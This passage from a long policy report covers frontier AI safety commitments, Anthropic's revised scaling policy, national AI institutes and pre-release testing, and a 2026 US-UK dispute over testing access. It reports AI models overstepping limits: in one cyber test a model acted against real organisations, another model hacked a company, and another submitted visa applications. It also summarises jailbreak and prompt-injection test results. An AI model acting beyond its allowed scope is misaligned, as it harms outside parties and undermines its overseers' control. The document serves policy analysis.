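Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies signed later: NVIDIA and Magic from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that further organisations were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

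Three Chinese companies have accepted written commitments on severe risks, although their government did not join the ministers' agreement in Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not among the twenty companies that made the commitments.

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, tracks the frameworks. The December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covers twelve, all from companies that signed the commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight signatories. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

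Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. Those nine include three Chinese companies, none of which had published one. The eight signatories without a framework also include Mistral, which missed a deadline tied to a summit in its own country, and the Technology Innovation Institute, whose country will host the 2028 summit. Every signatory had promised a framework. Some of the eight could argue that the commitments cover only frontier AI and that their models are too far behind to count, but they could have published a short framework explaining why they did not need more.

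METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, METR and Anthropic were the norm entrepreneurs and the summit gave them a platform. The summit led to at most the nine frameworks that came later, and a few of the companies that published those might have done so anyway.

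### What the frameworks contain

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting deployment or development, and oversight of whether the company follows its policy. It also looked for a schedule of evaluations and a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, since a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look harmless. The totals in the last column come from adding up METR's lists for each company.

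| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Elements present, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 5 |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 4 |

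The middle columns correspond to clauses 2 and 4 of the Seoul commitments. By METR's reading, three of the companies that published a framework set no capability thresholds, and six lack conditions for halting deployment, development or both. Cohere published a framework as promised, but it mostly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, and discriminatory or insecure outputs. It includes no capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment or development.

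METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a weak threshold counted as much as a strong one. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, while Meta's is whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If rival models already offered the same dangerous help, a new model might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. Governments could have removed such differences by setting common thresholds.

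METR is also not neutral, because it promoted the idea of frameworks and offers to help companies write them. However, it says that listing a framework does not mean endorsing it.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the original sixteen signatories. According to the press release about the results, carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most of the companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of their promise.

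Meta therefore did badly in the Midas Project's comparison but had all nine elements in METR's. The two comparisons are ten months apart and measure different things. METR checked whether a framework covered a subject, while the Midas Project assessed whether a company had done everything it said it would. The Midas Project's test is closer to the ordinary meaning of keeping a promise, but it depends more on the grader's judgement. It also came out only nine days after the Paris summit opened, too early to show much about how companies would apply what they had just written.

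### Do companies follow their frameworks?

Some evidence suggests that frameworks affect conduct. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards that its policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. These include classifiers, or filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic, its policy pushed it to develop these filters, and some other companies have since introduced similar ones. But Anthropic is describing its own motives, and a company that sells AI to businesses also has commercial reasons to prevent misuse.

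Companies did worse at first on a promise made at the earlier Bletchley summit. Four major developers agreed there to open their models to testing before release, but Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet given the British institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Outsiders can quickly compare a published framework with the Seoul commitments, but they usually cannot see whether staff ran the promised tests properly or whether managers ignored the results. Anthropic says it will commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures, but the review will not cover whether the resulting decisions were safe.

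### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally consisted of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic needed stricter safeguards in place before continuing. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

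Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of the policy. In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave the difficulty of measuring risk as one reason. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had more practice with thresholds than any other company, yet it often could not tell whether its models had crossed them, although the Seoul commitments had assumed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

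Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also expected to need some safeguards later that no single company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND considered it "currently not possible" to meet a security standard it had described for stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing model weights.

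The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

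Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards and promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding. An outside expert must review a risk report only if the report covers a model that could greatly speed up research in strategically important fields and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

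Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over all its competitors, or if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither condition covers a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards, which is the situation the company says it is preparing for.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, list the promises Anthropic gave up. For example, Anthropic still recommends that the industry protect model weights against theft by states, but no longer promises to do so itself. Williams and Freund think the changes make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits high risk and then justifies the release will attract much less attention than breaking a promise to pause, which would have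 caused public scrutiny and perhaps brought in regulators. They also worry that other companies will use the changes as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent.

They also suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. If the problem is collective action, they said, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

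In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely see a broken promise, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

However, the original promise was weaker than many people believed. As Williams and Freund point out, even the 2023 policy let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. For sixteen months, the promise to pause had therefore depended on what competitors did.

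Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to a more favourable view because they decided that being honest about constraints was better than leaving in place a promise that the company would not honour. That is a fair defence of the new policy, but not of Anthropic's conduct in the years before it. Williams and Freund themselves say that Anthropic let people think the commitment was binding.

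Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments is also debatable. Under clause 4, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic no longer promises this unconditionally. But the Seoul text also lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length, so a lawyer could argue that it complied. If so, a company can give up the strictest part of the commitments by explaining why.

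Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists two new versions in April 2026 and another in May, and the current version is 3.4.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, five days before Anthropic changed its policy, India's technology minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven participants. Seven had signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket, are Indian.

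The companies made two pledges. The first is to develop better measures of how AI is spreading through the economy and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit. The second is to improve how they test AI systems in different languages, cultures and local settings. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the minister introduces "two significant commitments" and then counts four, but the last three are all versions of the second pledge.

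These commitments cover a very different subject from Seoul's. Perrigo (2026) noted in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that they did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks. The pledges set no thresholds or conditions for stopping, so they would not require a company to hold back a product, whatever it learned from its usage data. They do meet needs that Seoul neglected. Governments want to know how AI is affecting jobs, and a model that works well in English may work badly in Kannada. Language testing can also help with safety, because safeguards developed mainly in English may fail in other languages.

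The New Delhi pledges are also less precise than the Seoul commitments. Those listed what companies' frameworks had to contain, so METR and the Midas Project could look for missing parts. In New Delhi, companies promised "insights" and stronger evaluations, but the announcement did not specify how many languages they should test, how well a model should perform, or which figures to publish. It will therefore be hard to judge whether Google has published enough about usage by June 2027, though anyone will be able to check whether it has published something.

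The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima Process. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) studied that framework's first reporting cycle for the Brookings Institution. They found that preparing the reports was useful to companies internally and externally, and that the flexible format attracted a wide range of participants. Flexibility is less helpful for usage data, because governments cannot combine the results into a picture of the economy if each company measures adoption in its own way.

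The New Delhi commitments did not replace those from Seoul, which still apply to all twenty signatories. But with many chief executives present, the Indian government asked for new commitments instead of asking the eight companies without a full framework when they would publish one.

### Are voluntary pledges empty?

The case against voluntary pledges is that a company looks responsible on the day it signs, but can miss the deadline or rewrite its policy if the promise becomes burdensome. Jimmy Pham, quoted in the Midas Project's press release, wanted governments and civil society to stop companies from benefiting from promises they do not keep. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in 2024 whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the government answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Eight companies then failed to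 publish a full framework, and the commitments included no penalty for this.

Defenders reply that a public promise lets people notice when a company retreats from it. This happened with Anthropic. Critics compared the new version of its policy with the old ones, which are still online, and newspapers reported the difference. Anthropic evidently felt it had to justify itself. Finnemore and Sikkink would take that as a sign that the company recognised a norm, as they did when the United States justified its use of land mines in Korea.

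Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU also drew on the companies' frameworks when they wrote legal requirements for frontier developers, as both Anthropic and Williams and Freund point out.

The reply is right about visibility, but visibility did not prevent the change. Anthropic lost some trust and went ahead because it thought falling behind its competitors would be worse. The benchmark also works unevenly, since critics can point out that Mistral has no framework but cannot accuse it of lowering a threshold. The company that promised the most in writing is the easiest to catch retreating, and others may conclude it is safer to promise less. Laws that apply to every developer would reduce this disadvantage, as would governments questioning every signatory, not just those with detailed policies.

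A summit host could question every signatory without new legal powers, much as the organisers in Seoul planned to follow up on Bletchley. Switzerland could ask all twenty Seoul signatories about their frameworks in June 2027, when the usage data that companies pledged in New Delhi will also be due.

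## What can a national institute test, and who gives it access?

A national AI safety institute can test any model that the public can use. Nearly every institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before its release, because it has no legal power to demand access. Consent was not enough in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October, but by then the British institute had missed at least one major model.

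### How the institutes compare

The figures for money and staff date from each body's launch unless the entry gives a year.

| Body | Home and legal basis | Money and staff | Main tasks | Power to compel companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of central government; no statute of its own | About £100 million; over a hundred technical experts in 2026 | Tests frontier models, studies safeguards and human control | None |
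| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | $10 million and about a dozen staff | Tests models under voluntary agreements, works on standards, assesses foreign models | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission; enforces the EU AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Supervises developers of general-purpose models | Can demand information, run evaluations and seek fines |
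| Japan AI Safety Institute | Housed in a public agency for information technology | Funded through its host agency | Writes guides to evaluation, coordinates ministries | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre | Researches testing methods and safe deployment | None |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Part of a state research institute; recognised in the AI Basic Act | Planned to grow to about 30 staff | Evaluates risks, researches policy | None; the science ministry enforces the Act |
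| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Part of the federal innovation department | C$50 million over five years | Funds and carries out research | None |
| France's INESIA | A grouping of existing public bodies, with no legal identity of its own | Uses its members' staff | Coordinates evaluation and research | None |

Bloomberg describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Its funding has not given it authority over developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on companies' goodwill and that Parliament would have to legislate to change that.

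The EU AI Office is the exception because it is a regulator. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents, among other things (CGTN, 2026). If a developer refuses to cooperate, the office can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the training company Enterprise DNA. By contrast, a company that refuses to give the British institute access risks some bad publicity.

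Still, the European powers mostly concern models that a company puts on the EU market, so they give the office little power over a model that a developer offers only to selected American organisations. The Commission has also had to negotiate for access. According to PPC Land, on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, a model that had worried officials in Washington and Brussels since its launch in April.

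### New names in London and Washington

The British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI.

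The institute's work changed less than its name. The British government had already left discrimination and misinformation to other forums when it planned the Bletchley summit. The institute continued to test for dangerous capabilities and to study the loss of human control. With the new name, the government ruled out a wider remit and described the work in terms that suited the US government better, days after the US vice president had warned in Paris against too much regulation.

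The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre stayed within NIST and remained the industry's contact for voluntary testing, but Lutnick also told it to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and to help guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The second task is strange for a testing body, because it gives the centre a stake in the commercial success of the companies it tests.

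The US institute made testing agreements with more companies after it was renamed CAISI. It had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 under its old name. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first to beat China.

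### How pre-release testing works

Testing starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer on who may use the model, how the institute will protect it from theft or leaks, and what the testers may disclose. The developer wants firm terms because an unreleased model is among its most valuable secrets.

The two sides also agree on the kind of access. Testers usually reach the model through an online connection, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They may test the version customers will use or, as CAISI's 2026 agreements allow, one with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need the customer version to measure how much effort a user needs to get around the safeguards. They also need a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, since a model that refuses to plan a cyber-attack may still be able to plan one.

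Testers get days or weeks with a model because the developer has a release date and competitors. They ask the model questions, or give it tools and a long task, such as breaking into a simulated network. They repeat each task because a model may fail several times before it succeeds, and they compare the scores with those of earlier models or human experts.

The institute reports its findings to the developer, which can repair faults before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. The company still decides whether to release. The institute publishes its findings last, and often only in part, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers.

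The British and American institutes carried out their first joint tests of this kind in late 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, cyber and software skills and the strength of its safeguards. In the British tests, it succeeded at 36% of apprentice-level cyber-security tasks, against 29% for the best earlier model used for comparison. The American testers tried publicly known methods of defeating its safeguards, and most of them worked. A month later the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of 40 public cyber-security challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. Both reports appeared after the models went on sale, in Sonnet's case four weeks after, so customers could not have used the results to decide whether to wait.

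By 2026 the tests themselves could cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the British institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers ran it 43 times with the usual cyber safeguards off and access to the real internet, which was then the institute's standard practice. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

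The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. In October, Anthropic released its own analysis on the same day as an independent report. The test served its purpose by revealing behaviour that a written quiz never would have, but some of the harm fell on outsiders. The institute deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result that was partly its own fault.

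### Chinese models and the question of neutrality

Nobody needs permission to test a model whose weights are free to download, as those of many of the best Chinese models are. CAISI published its first major assessment of these models in September 2025. It ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own computers and compared them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The DeepSeek models did worse than the American models on performance, cost and security. When CAISI used a common technique for defeating safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely to follow hostile instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Lutnick used the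 results to argue against relying on foreign AI, which he called dangerous and shortsighted.

Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the evaluation was political. He objected that readers would come away thinking the models were malicious, although CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or theft of users' data. He argued that weak safeguards are an ordinary engineering shortcoming and that anyone who downloads the weights can add stronger ones.

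Both sides have a point. Other laboratories can repeat CAISI's security tests because the models' weights are public, and a company choosing a model for customer service would want to know the results. But CAISI chose what to measure, and it looked for only one government's propaganda. It also publishes the faults of Chinese models under its own name, while much of what American agencies learn about unreleased American models stays with the developers and the government. An institute that wants other countries to accept its findings would have to run the same tests on Chinese and American models and publish both sets of results.

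### Washington builds its own review

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order on advanced AI. An early draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web. President Trump called off the signing because he disliked the text, and told reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead over China (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Trump signed a milder version, order 14409, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs agencies to create a classified method for measuring the cyber skills of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days. This section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory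 licence or permit.

Under the order, the government's 30 days of access come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", which the government helps select. News reports generally described the 30 days as a period before public release, but the order's wording matters more for other countries. A foreign institute is at best one of these partners, so the order already put Britain behind the United States in getting access.

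Ten days later the Commerce Department used a stronger tool, export controls. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that even Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence, and calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

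The ban also covered cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). As written, it would have applied to the European officials whose access to Mythos the Commission had just confirmed. Anthropic suspended access to the models, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The executive order had disclaimed any power to license AI models, but export law gave the government that power, at least over foreigners' access.

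Over the summer, the government worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched in July and received early access to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). By 3 August, officials had finalised the voluntary framework that the June order called for, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House declined to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

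Secrecy about the tests is easier to defend than secrecy about who takes part or what happens when a model does badly, because a published benchmark would show developers and adversaries what the NSA looks for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it, so nobody outside the agency has the role of catching mistakes. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers should assess the models, and that NIST should publish criteria for trusted partners.

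### The request of September 2026

On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the British institute had no part in testing the model before release. This had not happened with an Anthropic model before. Anthropic announced that it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations and working with the US government to widen access.

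On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations the same day. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried Reuters' account of the story, which cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter.

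Stan adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it had no access to Anthropic's model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

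The official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim does not quite fit the history. If the British had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, then earlier American reviews had left them time to test, whatever the order. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the government had begun to apply it more strictly.

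Some reports called the request an order. Either way, Anthropic had reason to comply, since the same government had taken two of its models off the market three months earlier.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. American developers could again share models with the British institute without getting into trouble with the government, according to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the Telegraph's explanation that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes. The restored access covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report.

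Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Counted from the first report about Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 32 days, a long time in a year when both companies released several major models. Even after the reported reversal, it is unclear whether American agencies still get access first.

### The American case for testing first

The US government said it wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. This makes sense for models that are good at finding software flaws. Such a model may find a way into a government network or a hospital, and the owner needs time to fix the flaw. Until then, each additional organisation that uses the model increases the risk that the flaw, or the model itself, could leak. The June order links the two tasks by also creating a clearinghouse where agencies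 and companies can share vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.

The risk of theft supports the same argument. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies could not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models. A government worried about theft may want few people to have access to a new model in its first weeks. The NSA can also test models against classified knowledge of American networks that it would not share in full even with a close ally.

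The United States can also claim a special responsibility for what American companies build, especially after that summer's incidents. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported three similar cases, according to Forlini. An American official could add that the British institute's test of Mythos 5 ended with the model acting against real organisations.

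These are good reasons for the United States to test a model first, but weaker reasons for keeping Britain out until after release. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so Britain needs warning of the same flaws. A second team may notice what the first missed, which is more useful when the first team's methods are secret and nobody else reviews them. Testers who use a model through a secure connection never hold its weights, so their access adds less risk of theft than sending a copy abroad would.

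If American agencies take two weeks and British testers get the next two, both can report before the launch, but if the American review runs until the launch, the British results will come too late to affect it. The June order limits the government's early access to 30 days, but Politico's account of the September request mentions no time limit. A developer facing close competition is unlikely to postpone a release so that a foreign institute can test the model.

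### The accord and the duty to report incidents

While British access was still in doubt, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

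Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The definition could matter more than the name if later rules use it to decide which systems they cover. Two weeks later, Narayan told a London audience that the world was entering "the age of super intelligence", but the phrase was common enough that he may not have taken it from Trump.

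The voluntary approach soon became partly compulsory. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing, one in May and the rest in August. The department had processed none of them. The next day the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies they must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models.

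*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. However, the task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. A week later, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

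A duty without a stated penalty looks much like soft law, except that companies know the government can act against them by other means, as Anthropic learned in June. Unlike testing, reporting also depends on the company's honesty. Anthropic came forward about the visa forms and drew a new federal rule within a day, and a company that saw this might be slower to come forward itself. A rule that protected prompt disclosure and punished concealment would reduce the temptation to delay.

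On 3 December, the heads of the task force and company leaders set deadlines for the accord's four main goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). At the Seoul summit, companies had promised only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". The accord, though nonbinding, may therefore give outside auditors a more definite role than the summit did, provided they are free to report unfavorable findings about their clients.

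### Testing by consent

The dispute separates two norms that people often treat as one. The first, that some government should examine the most capable models before release, grew stronger in 2026. An administration that scrapped its predecessor's requirement to share safety tests when it came to office was asking developers for early access within 18 months, and signing up more of them. Companies complied, although the order described the process as voluntary.

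The evidence is much weaker for the second norm, that other governments should also be able to examine these models. One request from Washington was enough to suspend the arrangement with America's closest testing partner, and neither developer publicly refused. The official who defended the request evidently felt some need to justify it, but the reason given was that America comes first, with no promise that Britain would be next. The known consequences for the United States were some criticism and lobbying by a minister. The lobbying worked, so the relationship had some value, but an institute in a country with less influence in Washington could not count on the same result.

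Britain could make access compulsory for any company that sells its models there. Narayan promised in October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), to legislate "wherever necessary". However, the amendments that the Telegraph expected that day would tighten infrastructure operators' duty to report AI-related breaches, not give the institute a right to test models. Even if a law did give it that right, a company could not obey both governments if the US Commerce Department forbade it to show an unreleased model to foreigners. It would probably obey the United States, where most of its offices, staff and computers are, and keep the model out of Britain. The European Commission would face the same difficulty, even though its market has far more customers.

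Partnerships between institutes do not remove their dependence on AI companies either. Britain and Canada agreed to work together in October 2026, which may help both institutes, but neither government controls the companies that make the leading American models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want the British institute to rely less on privileged access. They suggest that it help build a domestic industry of independent testers and research ways to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. Evaluators in the United States and several other institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Washington cannot take away the influence this gives the institute by making a request to two companies. But the institute still needs access, because testers cannot use the software to find faults in a model they have never been allowed to run.

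The American government could make allied testing more dependable while still getting access to models first. It could publish the criteria for trusted partners, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends, name the British institute as one, and set how many days before a model's release the institute may start testing. Britain could then cite a written commitment the next time a model arrived late.

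## How do institutes from several countries test AI together?

Institutes from several countries test AI together by asking the same models the same questions and working out why their results differ. They do this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its three published joint exercises have revealed more about how to test models than about how dangerous any model is. In July 2026 the members completed their first common guidance, which covers how to measure what a model can do but not which results should cause concern.

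### A forum without powers

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was called in 2024, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (2024) set four priorities: research, common practices for testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members only "plan" to do these things, and the description of each priority includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement gives the Network no power to bind its members, demand a model from a company or settle a disagreement between two institutes.

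The launch also brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). But the joint exercises, mostly on models with freely available weights, became the Network's most distinctive work.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks |
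| Languages, first presented in February 2025 | Every member except the United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages |
| Agents, 2025 | Every member except the United States | Six unnamed models, two of them only as judges | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking challenges |

### The pilot

The three institutes that ran the pilot deliberately chose easy tests because they wanted to rehearse working together. They knew the best models already scored close to the maximum on at least two of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Their experts met weekly and recorded every choice they made. They also tested the model with two programs, the British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

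One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but the Americans got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The stated margins of error were only about half a point, so chance could not explain the gap. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to pick out the final number. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

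The teams deliberately used different instructions on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model invents answers. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions and told the model to reason before answering, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. This time the scores differed because the teams had measured different things, not because anyone had made a mistake. The American score reflects what the model could do with help, while the other two are closer to what an ordinary user would get.

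### Why shared settings matter

The number of attempts can change a score even more than the instructions do. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. Its score then depends on the rule for counting a task as solved:

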